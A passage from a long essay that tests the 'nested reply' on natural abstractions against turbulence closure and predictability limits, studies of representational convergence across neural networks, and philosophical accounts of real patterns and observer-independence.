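The cascade ends at about 0.2 mm. Above that, an eddy half the size of another takes 63% as long to turn over, so no two neighbouring sizes differ in timescale the way the fly's spot and room do. Whatever delay we choose, information about some eddies will be only partly lost. After five seconds, the 100-metre eddies have changed little and the one-metre eddies have gone, but the 10-metre eddies are in between.

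There is a large gap in scale just below the smallest eddies. Between collisions, a molecule of air travels about a two-thousandth of the width of the smallest eddy. This gap is why the equations of fluids work without including individual molecules. The trouble for the nested reply starts above it, where no gap separates the larger eddies from the smaller ones.

### What averaging leaves behind

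A computer would need more than 10²⁰ grid points to simulate every eddy in a cubic kilometre of this air. Engineers therefore average the velocity over patches of some width and try to predict only the averages. But a moving fluid carries its own momentum, so its equations contain the velocity multiplied by itself. The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages.

Suppose half of a patch moves at 1 m/s and the other half at 3 m/s. The average velocity is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. If the whole patch moved at 2 m/s, both numbers would be 4. The two patches have the same average velocity but carry momentum at different rates, so they affect their neighbours differently. Writing u for the velocity in one direction, the equation for the averages needs the extra term

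τ = average of u² − (average of u)².

We can derive an equation for τ, but it contains averages of three velocities multiplied together, the equation for those contains averages of four, and so on. This *closure problem* arises at every width. By the rules above, eddies smaller than a tenth of the largest size hold about 22% of the energy, those smaller than a hundredth hold 5%, and those smaller than a thousandth hold 1%. The missing share of the energy shrinks steadily as the patches get smaller, with no sudden drop to mark a good place to stop.

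In *large-eddy simulation*, the width usually follows from the grid spacing, which depends on how much computing power the engineer has. A common rule of thumb is to make the grid fine enough to capture about 80% of the energy. A formula then approximates the effect of the smaller eddies. The best-known formula, which the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed in 1963, treats this effect as extra viscosity. The amount depends on the width and on how sharply the averaged velocity varies from place to place, multiplied by an adjustable constant. Engineers often set the constant to about 0.17 for turbulence far from walls and about 0.1 for flow in a channel. The ordinary viscosity of air needs no such adjustment, because molecular motion happens at much smaller scales than the eddies.

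There is also an exact way to eliminate variables, which the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed. A weight on a spring shows how it works. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity and b the friction, in units that make the other constants equal to 1:

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −x − bv.

To describe the weight by its position alone, we solve the second equation for v and put the result into the first:

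dx/dt = −∫₀ᵗ e^(−b(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−bt) v(0).

The integral is a *memory* term, which depends on where the weight has been. The last term depends on the starting velocity. Someone who tracks only position doesn't know that velocity, so they have to treat the term as noise. If the weight hangs in thick honey, b is large, the past's effect on both terms fades almost at once, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −x/b, which depends only on the present position. In air, b is small, so the past still has a significant effect on the motion.

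*Non-Markovian Closure Models for Large Eddy Simulations using the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2016) applies this method to turbulence because the method does not require a scale gap. The largest eddies that averaging removes last almost as long as the smallest ones it keeps, so the memory doesn't fade before the averages change. The averaged velocity therefore fails Robertson's test of autonomy, since its present value is not enough to predict its future. A record of past averages improves the prediction, but some noise remains.

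The lack of a gap alone doesn't cause this problem. A still gas has no gap either, since differences in its density fade at every size. But the diffusion equation never multiplies the density by itself, so the density averaged over patches of any width obeys the same equation, with no extra terms. Turbulence is harder because eddies of different sizes also change one another.

### How errors reach the large eddies

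In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked how long it takes for an error in the smallest motions of the atmosphere to spoil a forecast of the largest. A simple version of his argument supposes that an error in eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in about one turnover time. If T is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in extremely small ones reaches the largest after

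T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) ≈ 2.7T.

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. In the wind described above, it comes to 270 seconds. An observer who knew every eddy down to about 125 metres could predict the largest ones for about 228 seconds. One who knew every eddy down to a metre could predict them for about 269 seconds, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add less than two seconds.

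In the box of gas, by contrast, each thousandfold improvement in precision extended the forecast by the same amount. Valadão and colleagues note that this logarithmic rule applies again below the smallest eddies, where viscosity smooths the flow. But it doesn't help there, because errors in this wind would grow about 2.7-fold every three milliseconds. To gain ten seconds, we would have to shrink the initial error by a factor with more than 1,300 digits, and the random motion of molecules would disturb the flow long before that.

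Lorenz estimated that in the real atmosphere, motions the size of a cumulus cloud are predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. In *Atmospheric predictability*, Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) found that whether a limit exists depends on how quickly energy falls off towards small scales. If it falls off slowly, as in the cascade, the limit is finite unless a forecast resolves the scales at which viscosity acts. If it falls off steeply enough, better measurements can extend the forecast indefinitely. The fluid therefore determines whether a finite limit exists, regardless of who makes the forecast.

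Lorenz later reran his model with a gap in its range of scales, according to Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2023) in *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*. Predictability at scales of 625 to 1,250 km rose from about one day to about four. This is close to a direct test of what the nested reply needs. Shen and colleagues warn, however, that the 1969 model left out friction, radiation and other processes, so its times are rough. They also review more recent global simulations, some fine enough to represent storms, which give an overall limit of two to three weeks.

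A wind tunnel experiment gives some support to the idea that the initial error eventually stops mattering. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, used 1,000 seconds of wind speeds, recorded 25,000 times a second at one point. For each of about two million moments, they found the 50 earlier moments with the most similar readings and measured how quickly these matches diverged. Closer matches stayed closer at first, but after a third of a second their initial closeness made no difference. Any chaotic flow would eventually do this, so the better evidence is an intermediate stage in which the differences grew more slowly than exponentially, as the theory predicts. However, the readings covered only one component of velocity at one point, so the surrounding flow could still have been very different at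 two matching moments.

Small eddies may also matter less in practice than Lorenz's argument suggests. In *Atmospheric Predictability*, Durran and Gingrich (2014) used a modified version of his model and found that the damage to a forecast depends on the absolute size of an error and hardly at all on its scale. In the wind above, missing the one-millimetre eddies is an error of 0.1 m/s, the same as misjudging the speed of the largest eddies by 1%. In forecasts of two winter storms, the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales and grew there without first spreading up from smaller scales. A forecaster with ordinary instruments may therefore lose little by ignoring the small eddies, because her large-scale errors would spoil the forecast anyway.

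### Forecasts without the small scales

Weather models trained on past data show how well the weather can be forecast from the large scales alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the neural network Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small errors grew too slowly in it. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

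A shorter step also requires running the network more often, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network given all the variables at every step. They explain that the first network learns the average effect of the fast variables without learning how quickly they magnify errors.

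An ideal forecaster could never do worse by knowing more, so this result concerns forecasters that make mistakes. The argument from distance is about such agents, since it assumes limited memory and computing power. The result therefore supports the nested reply, because it shows that a large-scale summary can be very useful even when the missing detail affects the future.

But such models do poorly on unprecedented extremes, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four other learned models and found that three failed to reproduce the transfer of energy from small scales to large ones, despite their skilful forecasts. All four struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors.

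### The choice of width

Suppose an engineer at a wind farm averages the wind over 100 metres, while the pilot of a small drone averages it over one metre. The engineer's averages can be calculated from the pilot's, so the summaries nest. Anyone else who averages over the same patches in the same way will get the same numbers. The engineer and the pilot can also share the concept of an eddy, because eddies between the largest and smallest sizes behave alike, rather like patches in a magnet at its critical temperature.

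But nothing in the air makes 100 metres a better width than 90 or 110. The engineer's blades, budget and tolerance determine the width, and her averages still don't contain everything that affects their own future. The smallest summary that did would include some detail below 100 metres, and how much would depend on how far ahead and how accurately she wanted to predict. The third premise of the nested reply, that most finer detail disappears before it reaches the smaller boundary, is therefore only partly true here, since detail well below the chosen width fades but detail just below it doesn't.

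### What small eddies have in common

Small eddies are hard to track, but their statistics may be nearly the same everywhere. In 1941 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed that these statistics depend only on the fluid's viscosity and on the average rate at which energy passes down the cascade. In the wind above, this rate is about one watt per kilogram of air. We can estimate it from eddies of any size by dividing the cube of an eddy's speed by its size, so the engineer and the drone pilot would get the same answer. The energy rate stays about the same down the cascade while the details of what stirred the air fade, so the cascade resembles a chain of nested boundaries, except that it runs from large to small.

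Buaria and Pumir (2024), in *Universality of extreme events in turbulent flows*, tested whether even rare, violent small-scale motions are universal. They compared simulated turbulence with no preferred direction, a simulated channel flow and measurements from a laboratory mixing tank. When they matched the flows by the intensity of their small-scale motion, the statistics agreed closely, but only far from walls and where the average speed varies little across the flow. *Data-driven model for Lagrangian evolution of velocity gradients in incompressible turbulent flows* (2023) concludes that a model of the small scales is more likely to work for many flows than a model of the large ones.

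The universality may not be exact. *Fluctuations of statistics among subregions of a turbulence velocity field* (2008) recounts an objection by the physicist Lev Landau, who pointed out that the local energy rate varies over large distances and that this variation differs between flows. Some trace of the stirring can therefore reach the small eddies. Even exact universality would only help agents who need statistics. An engineer can use statistics to estimate how often a strong gust will hit a blade, but to predict the next gust she has to measure the approaching eddies.

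## Neural networks trained on data at different scales

Separately trained neural networks are a stricter test of the nested reply than the wind-farm engineer and the drone pilot. The engineer and the pilot choose what to average, so they can tell each other how to convert the numbers, but nobody tells a network which summaries to form. If the world determines a summary at every scale, networks trained on similar data should form similar summaries of both fine detail and broad categories.

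Three possible findings are easy to confuse. First, networks trained at the same scale may agree with one another. Second, a network trained on fine detail may contain whatever a network trained on a coarser description has learned, so that someone could translate from fine to coarse. Third, networks that could use several scales may settle on the same one. The nested reply depends on the first two. To explain why different minds share concepts, it also requires those minds to settle on the same scales. Most of the evidence so far is about agreement at one scale.

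### Comparing two networks

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and compare how the inputs relate to each other in each network's representations. Comparing the lists number by number would be pointless, because they may differ in length and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

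The simplest measure is *mutual nearest neighbours*. For pictures and captions, it works like this:

1. Take n pictures with captions. Give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model.
2. For each picture, find the k other pictures with the closest representations.
3. For its caption, find the k other captions with the closest representations.
4. Work out what share of the k neighbours is the same in both, and average over all the pictures.

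Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) by chance.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. Let A_ij be the similarity of inputs i and j in one network, after subtracting the row and column averages, and let B_ij be the same for the other network. Then

CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij²).

It equals 1 if the two tables of similarities are identical except for an overall scale factor. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) ranks all the pairs from most to least alike in each network, then correlates the rankings.

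These measures can give different results for the same two networks. If every distance in one network is the square root of the corresponding distance in the other, all the neighbours and rankings match, but CKA is below 1.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality. They found that as vision networks and language models get larger, they measure the distance between inputs in more similar ways. In one test, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks, even though they had learned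 from text.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that width and depth can make larger networks look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Width can raise the CKA score expected by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for randomly paired inputs as D/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and D is the number of directions in which each network's representations effectively vary. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.1 for 100 directions and 0.5 for 500. The chance score for overlap between ten nearest neighbours is 1%, whatever the size of the network. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a close match by luck.

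Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions many times, finding the best match between layers each time, and setting the zero of the scale at a score that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

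It is still unclear whether networks also converge on the overall layout. Shi and colleagues showed that correcting a best match across layers can itself reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its original direction.

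*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looks for overall agreement in another way. It joins all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that two networks share. More capable networks shared more links, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this is weaker evidence of a common layout than it seems.

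### Broad categories and fine distinctions

The ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which is not very near. The closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched collections of up to 15 million captioned pictures. A vision network could then find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

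The vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures, and 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. The second figure is still thousands of times higher than chance, but most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that Koepke and colleagues had failed to filter out. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, the overlap stayed about the same at every size.

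Shi and colleagues note that adding pictures while keeping ten neighbours shrinks the neighbourhood, so the drop in agreement comes at least partly from comparing the networks at a finer scale. This makes the result more useful for the nested reply, because the same two networks agree at a coarse scale but hardly at all at a fine one.

The link with capability also depends on scale. Among a million pictures, stronger language models agreed with the vision network no more than weaker ones did on a picture's ten nearest neighbours, but they still agreed more on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pictures. Agreement levelled off among models with better reasoning and general knowledge, but partly continued to rise with how well the models predict text.

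Networks of the same kind can agree in fine detail. Two vision networks, or two language models, kept an overlap of 35 to 62% in the larger collections. This fits the nested reply, under which agreement is expected only between agents that meet a system at the same boundary. A caption is a boundary further out than the photograph it describes, so a network that reads captions lacks much of the photograph's detail. But one of the matched pairs was two sizes of OpenLlama, whose agreement may reflect their shared design and training data.

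Longer captions should bring the two boundaries closer together. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using computer-written captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language networks rose with caption length at first, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), it reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision networks. They conclude that the networks organise the same information differently. However, even a 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows.

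They also conclude that the disagreement is greatest in the fine detail, but their figures support this less clearly. For the order of photographs within a single class, vision and language networks reached 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision networks. For the layout of the classes themselves, they scored 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision networks. By this measure, vision and language networks agree about as well within classes as between them. The collapse in shared neighbours is therefore better evidence that they disagree in the fine detail.

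### Do the networks agree because people chose the data?

People's choices about what to record could explain the agreement more simply than the structure of the world does. People photograph things that interest them, with cameras built for the light that people can see, and they write about the same things. A vision network and a language model may both have a concept of a car because people photograph and describe cars. On this view, networks have converged on the human-scale world as people record it. Networks trained on simulated atoms or on maps of galaxies might learn different concepts that can't be translated into ours. Even a network trained on all these data together might learn separate sets of concepts for different scales.

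The nested reply is consistent with part of this, since it also implies that networks will form different summaries depending on the scale of their training data. But it contradicts the claim that no translation exists, because an exact summary for a near boundary determines the summary for any boundary that encloses it.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that scale alone doesn't determine whether systems share representations. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that matters to a particular animal. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. Bosch and colleagues expect two systems to share representations where their senses, bodies, goals and experience overlap, and to differ elsewhere without either being wrong. Some overlaps may be very wide, since sight, touch and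 echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

Scale does not easily explain one of their examples. Most vision networks with standard training recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on shape. This difference can appear even when both are shown the same photograph of a cat, in which fur and outline are equally available.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three networks of the same design on ten million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. The researchers then showed all three networks everyday pictures and tested how well each network's representations predicted the brain activity of people who had looked at the same pictures.

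Training made all three networks more brain-like, so even the network trained on images of cells learned something useful about everyday scenes. Raugel and colleagues attribute this to simple visual patterns that occur in all three kinds of image. The network trained on everyday photographs still matched the brain best in most regions, including the first area of the cortex to process vision. This supports the view that human-scale data make networks more human-like. But the experiment compared each network with brains, not with the other two networks, and satellite images differ from photographs in viewpoint and content as well as scale.

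### Models of atoms

Networks that learn from data about atoms agree with one another, and photographs can't explain that agreement. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks on five datasets of molecules, materials and proteins. Some networks take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, and others read a molecule as a string of letters or a protein as a sequence of amino acids.

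The representations of networks with different kinds of input were significantly aligned. On a measure based on neighbours, networks that read strings and networks that used atomic positions were more closely aligned than the best-matched vision and language networks had been. Alignment between protein networks that used sequences and those that used structures was nearly twice that of the best such pairs for small molecules. Among networks that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one. General language models, trained on ordinary internet text, were also aligned with the specialised networks when given molecules as strings. These results count against the idea that atomic data must lead to untranslatable concepts, although a string already specifies which atoms are bonded to each other.

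Training data still made a large difference. On familiar materials, networks of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than networks of the same design trained on different datasets. *MACE-OFF*, a network trained on small organic molecules, predicted their energies well but had little in common with the other accurate networks. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) adds that the representations of such networks keep a strong bias from their original training even after further training on new data. Shared data can therefore explain similarities between networks at the atomic scale too, where the data come from simulations instead of photographs.

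High agreement between networks is evidence of a natural abstraction only if the networks also predict well. Edamadaka and colleagues gave networks trained on materials a set of large molecules unlike anything in their training. Nearly all the networks predicted the molecules' energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. They agreed because they had all lost the features that distinguish complex molecules from one another. The information that remained depended mostly on the design of the network.

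On familiar materials, weak networks made larger errors and also disagreed with one another. Good summaries seem to be more alike than poor ones, at least among networks that share a task. But that task was usually to predict energies or forces, so these results can't separate the influence of the atoms from that of the task.

### Models of galaxies

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of networks at the other extreme of scale, on images and spectra of galaxies. Most of the networks had learned mainly from everyday images or text. The study used a linear formula to estimate each galaxy's mass, rate of star formation and redshift (a measure of its distance) from a network's representation. Larger networks generally gave better estimates.

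There was more agreement about which galaxies were neighbours between networks that gave better estimates. Within families of networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.72, while CKA showed no significant trend. Agreement with a network trained on spectra also increased, even though a spectrum is a list of brightnesses at different wavelengths rather than an image.

*AstroPT*, the one image network trained mainly on galaxies, followed the same trends as the others. This is only modest evidence against the idea that galaxy data leads to alien concepts, since it comes from one family of networks and three physical quantities. The DINOv3 family was an exception to the pattern. Its larger networks were more like the network that had trained them and less like those of other families, so Borrell and colleagues left the family out of their later tests.

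In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested for more than shared neighbours. They applied 36 networks to galaxies that more than one telescope had observed. In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer showed significant agreement in neighbours. They then fitted a linear formula to estimate redshift from a network's representation of one telescope's images, and applied it unchanged to the same network's representation of another telescope's images.

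R² is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. With images from a single telescope, the estimates had an average R² of 0.50. Across telescopes, every R² was negative, with a median of −1.43.

Shared neighbours don't guarantee that a formula will transfer. If someone turns a map on its side, every house keeps its neighbours, but the rule that north is at the top no longer works. A new formula, or a learned correction between the two telescopes, might well restore the estimates, but Duraphe and colleagues deliberately allowed neither. The result shows that two representations can group the same galaxies in similar ways without being interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the networks lack a common concept of redshift.

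### Translation between scales and the choice of scale

None of these experiments tests whether someone can translate between networks trained at different scales. All the similarity measures require both networks to receive the same objects, perhaps in different forms. A network for crystals and a network for galaxies have no objects in common, so a low score between them would have no clear meaning. The protein experiments come close to testing translation across scales, but a sequence and a structure are two descriptions of the same molecule, not views from a near and a far boundary.

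A suitable test could use a simulated gas. One network would learn from the positions and velocities of the molecules, and another from the density, flow and temperature of small patches. For each state of the gas, researchers would try to predict each network's representation from the other's. If the nested reply is right, the molecular network's representation should determine the other one, but not the reverse. Edamadaka and colleagues already use a measure, *information imbalance*, that shows which of two representations contains more information.

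The prediction could fail even if the exact summaries nest. If its memory is limited, a network trained on molecular data might discard information the other network needs. The two networks also might not meet the conditions of the theorem about natural latents.

These studies also don't show that networks would settle on the same scale, because cameras, telescopes and simulations had fixed the scale of the data before training began. Researchers set the scale of the comparison too when they chose the number of neighbours and inputs, so the same vision network and language model could seem to agree in one experiment and disagree in another.

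Koepke and colleagues reduced each network's representation of ImageNet to its few strongest patterns of variation. Agreement between vision and language networks peaked at an RSA of 0.75 with only three patterns and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Both kinds of network seem to give most weight to the same broad distinctions. But people chose the photographs and the classes, and people also care about those broad distinctions. A clearer test would train networks with little memory on data that contain several scales at once, such as video in which single leaves and whole trees both move, and check which movements each network tracks.

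## Whether dependence on scale is dependence on the observer

Researchers who compare neural networks choose the scale of the comparison but not the result. Anyone who looks for the ten nearest neighbours among the same 1,024 pictures will find the same overlap between the same two networks. The nested reply is a similar claim about the world, that agents may choose a boundary but not the summary they find there. It is less clear whether this makes summaries independent of the observer. *Scientific Realism and Ontological Relativity* (2016) describes a closely related dispute in the philosophy of science over whether kinds of things are "out there" or exist only because creatures like us classify things.

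### Relative without being subjective

Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 m/s through a train moving at 30 m/s. Her speed is 1 m/s relative to the train and 31 m/s relative to the track. Neither number is a matter of opinion, and someone in a passing car can work out both. An empty train would work equally well as a frame of reference. The blog post *The ontology of biology 3* also distinguishes relativity from subjectivity, and gives mountains as an example of something objective. A mountain is a pattern of elevations, and any properly calibrated instrument will show the same elevations, whoever reads it.

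Summaries differ from speeds in two ways. First, we can convert speeds in either direction by adding or subtracting 30, but we can generally convert summaries only outwards, from a near boundary to one that encloses it. Second, the train is no better than the track for describing motion, but some boundaries have much smaller summaries than others. This difference in size is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on who is looking.

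In a 2007 book, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross argued that claims about what exists should be relative to "(real, mind-independent) scales at which nature is measurable" (quoted by Ladyman and Lorenzetti in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*). On this view, mountains exist at the scale of landscapes but not at the scale of electrons. A physicist can also accept both Newton's gravitational force and Einstein's theory, in which gravity is not a force, because the two theories describe different scales. The philosopher David Wallace points out that almost all of physics has a limited scope, since physicists study stars, metals or plasmas rather than everything at once.

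Looking at how scales are related helps show that they are independent of minds. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman gives the example of light. We can treat light as straight rays when its wavelength is small compared with the things it meets. Green light spreads by about 0.003 degrees when it passes through a hole one centimetre wide, and by about six degrees through a slit five micrometres wide. Someone who uses rays to predict what happens at the slit will get the wrong answer, however convenient rays would be.

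The choice of description still depends partly on the investigator's purpose. Ladyman quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if the distances between its parts don't matter for the investigation. So a planet is a particle to someone calculating its orbit, but not to a geologist. Ladyman replies that the world limits which descriptions work for a given purpose. For example, classical mechanics is useless for describing electrons.

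### Real patterns

Ladyman and Ross built on *Real Patterns*, a 1991 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose main example was the Game of Life. Listing the state of every cell in a 100 × 100 grid takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only one glider, 18 bits are enough to give its position and shape. We can then predict its path without updating every cell, because it moves one cell diagonally every four steps. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found that description. Franklin and Robertson, in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, quote his remark that such patterns are "there for the picking up".

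Dennett accepted that the same data can contain several real patterns. He imagined two people betting on a series of events. Each relies on a different pattern and allows for a different rate of error, and both can get rich. The data determine how often each pattern will fail, but not which pattern a person should use. Agents at different boundaries are in much the same position.

In one version of Ladyman and Ross's definition, a real pattern must support predictions from at least one "physically possible perspective". Nobody has to occupy that perspective, just as nobody has to ride in the train, so the definition doesn't require an actual observer. Ladyman explains that it mentions perspectives because anyone who uses a theory is part of the world and can't fully describe themselves within the theory.

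The philosopher Matthias Egg raised a similar objection about quantum mechanics, arguing that Ladyman and Ross's account relied on measurement and therefore on people who measure. Ladyman and Lorenzetti reply that they can use decoherence instead, in which a quantum system's surroundings, such as air and light, effectively select one outcome without anyone being there.

### Irrelevant to what?

Abstractions could also depend on the observer through the choice of what a summary has to predict. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, defines when a detail can safely be ignored. Suppose variables X and Y each make a difference to an effect E. Y is *conditionally irrelevant* to E, given X, if further changes in Y make no difference to E once X is fixed.

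Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives an example from chemistry. The forces inside an atom's nucleus matter to chemists, because without them there would be no stable atoms. But given a few quantities such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, further details about those forces make no difference to chemical behaviour. This closely resembles Wentworth's definition of a summary for planning, except that in his definition the effect is everything outside the neighbourhood.

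Woodward stresses that a detail is irrelevant only relative to a particular effect. The temperature and volume of a fixed amount of gas are enough to explain its pressure, whatever the individual molecules are doing. But we need quantum mechanics to explain how much heat it takes to warm the gas by one degree. Both effects are large-scale properties of the same gas, so scale alone doesn't determine which details we can ignore.

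People choose which effects to explain, and their limited memory and computing power give them a reason to prefer a few variables. But wanting a short explanation doesn't guarantee that one exists, because in some systems no small set of variables makes the remaining details irrelevant. Where such a set does exist, Woodward considers its existence a fact about nature. He claims only that an explanation using the few variables is no worse than one using all the details. That is enough for the nested reply, which doesn't require the customer's summary of a watch to be better than the watchmaker's.

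One observer's limits can also be facts about the world for another observer. Woodward credits the philosopher William Wimsatt with the point that what an animal can perceive affects what causes its behaviour. A person runs because she sees a tiger, and she would run however its molecules were arranged, since she can't see them. A biologist with a microscope would still need the category "tiger" to explain why the person ran.

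### Selecting an index and defining one

Critics can reply that agreement is easy to reach once we specify enough. Everyone can agree that coriander tastes of soap to Ann, but this doesn't make the taste a property of coriander alone. Similarly, a bacterium's best summary depended on its body and task as well as on its surface, and the best summary of a cup depended on the gripper, so in these cases "relative to a boundary" means "relative to this agent".

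The critics are right that the agent matters, but she can matter in two ways. She *selects* a scale if the available scales, and the summary at each, would be the same without her. She *defines* a scale if the scales or summaries depend on what she thinks or wants. For example, the directions of the stars depend on where a viewer stands, but a camera in the same place would record the same directions, so the viewer only selects them. People defined the constellations by deciding which stars to join into a hunter or a bear, and other cultures joined them differently.

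By this standard, an agent usually only selects her summary, even when her body or goals determine which one she uses. For example, a physicist can calculate the best estimate a cell could make with given receptors without having such receptors herself. Bodies are physical objects, and we can express a goal as a variable to predict or control.

The original claim was that a distance, duration or resolution is enough to fix a summary. If defending observer-independence this way means we also have to specify instruments, grippers, targets and tolerances, the claim becomes much weaker. It is then close to the claim that every well-defined prediction problem has a best answer, which would be true even in a world with no natural abstractions.

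### Is any summary useful in general?

A defender could try to recover the stronger claim by arguing that some summaries are useful for unusually many purposes. Pressure, for example, helps us predict many things, so it may be natural whatever an agent wants.

In *Why does generalization work*, Soto argues that this reasoning is circular. Pressure seems important because it is related to temperature, or to whether a human can survive in a room, but we already track or care about these variables. He also thinks that we can't avoid the problem by counting how many variables a summary predicts, because for any way of grouping states, we can construct more variables that it predicts.

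A short calculation supports him. Suppose a gas has a finite number of detailed states, and each leads to a different later state. If we divide the starting states into 1,000 groups in any way, knowing the group is enough to answer exactly 2^1000 yes-or-no questions about the later state, because the answer for each group can be yes or no. The number is the same whether the groups are ranges of pressure or depend on the tenth digit of one molecule's position.

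Robertson's test of autonomy, that we can predict a variable's future from its present value, isn't enough to solve this. In a deterministic gas, the variable "which half of the box contained molecule 7 at noon" passes the test perfectly, because the exact state at any later time determines the answer and the answer never changes. But by one o'clock, nobody could measure the gas precisely enough to find the answer.

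The limits of measurement are a better reason to prefer some groupings. A reader of Soto's essay illustrated this with a strange version of "red" that includes wavelengths such as 402, 505 and 780 nanometres but leaves out many of those in between. If we divide visible light, from 400 to 800 nanometres, into 400 equal bands, describing a continuous range takes about 18 bits, enough to specify its two ends, while describing an arbitrary set of bands takes 400. An instrument that is wrong by a few nanometres will rarely misclassify light as inside or outside a broad range, but for the arbitrary set it will do little better than chance.

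Soto could reply that these wavelengths are scattered only in our ordering, and that another observer might order them differently. But instruments are made of matter, and light of nearly equal wavelengths usually affects matter in nearly the same way. Soto is right that usefulness to every conceivable observer singles nothing out, but usefulness to observers who are made of matter and measure with finite precision favours pressure over tenth digits. This restriction still refers to observers, but only to limits that physics places on all of them.

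Measurability doesn't reduce the candidates to one. The rough position of a molecule and the spread of a rare isotope are also measurable, and neither can be determined from pressure. Soto has suggested defining a natural abstraction as a good summary for most observers, on average. He noted that it would be hard to decide how to take the average, and that the average would be of little use if observers' summaries differed greatly.

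Soto also speculates that a universe could look random to us but contain complex patterns, perhaps even agents, that we can't recognise. A reader asked for a mathematical example of two such sets of patterns sharing one substrate, other than a universe that splits into two unrelated parts. Soto agreed that this was the right next question, but doubted that anyone could exclude the trivial cases without being arbitrary.

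### Does the hypothesis exclude anything?

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises the concern that the hypothesis could become trivial. If minds share abstractions only when they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, the hypothesis approaches what the essay calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that identical minds will use the same abstractions.

The nested reply faces a version of this charge. If we shrink the neighbourhood far enough, any detail affects something outside it. For example, the position of one atom in a cup affects the next atom. If this effect is enough to make the position a natural abstraction, every detail is natural relative to some neighbourhood, and the hypothesis excludes nothing.

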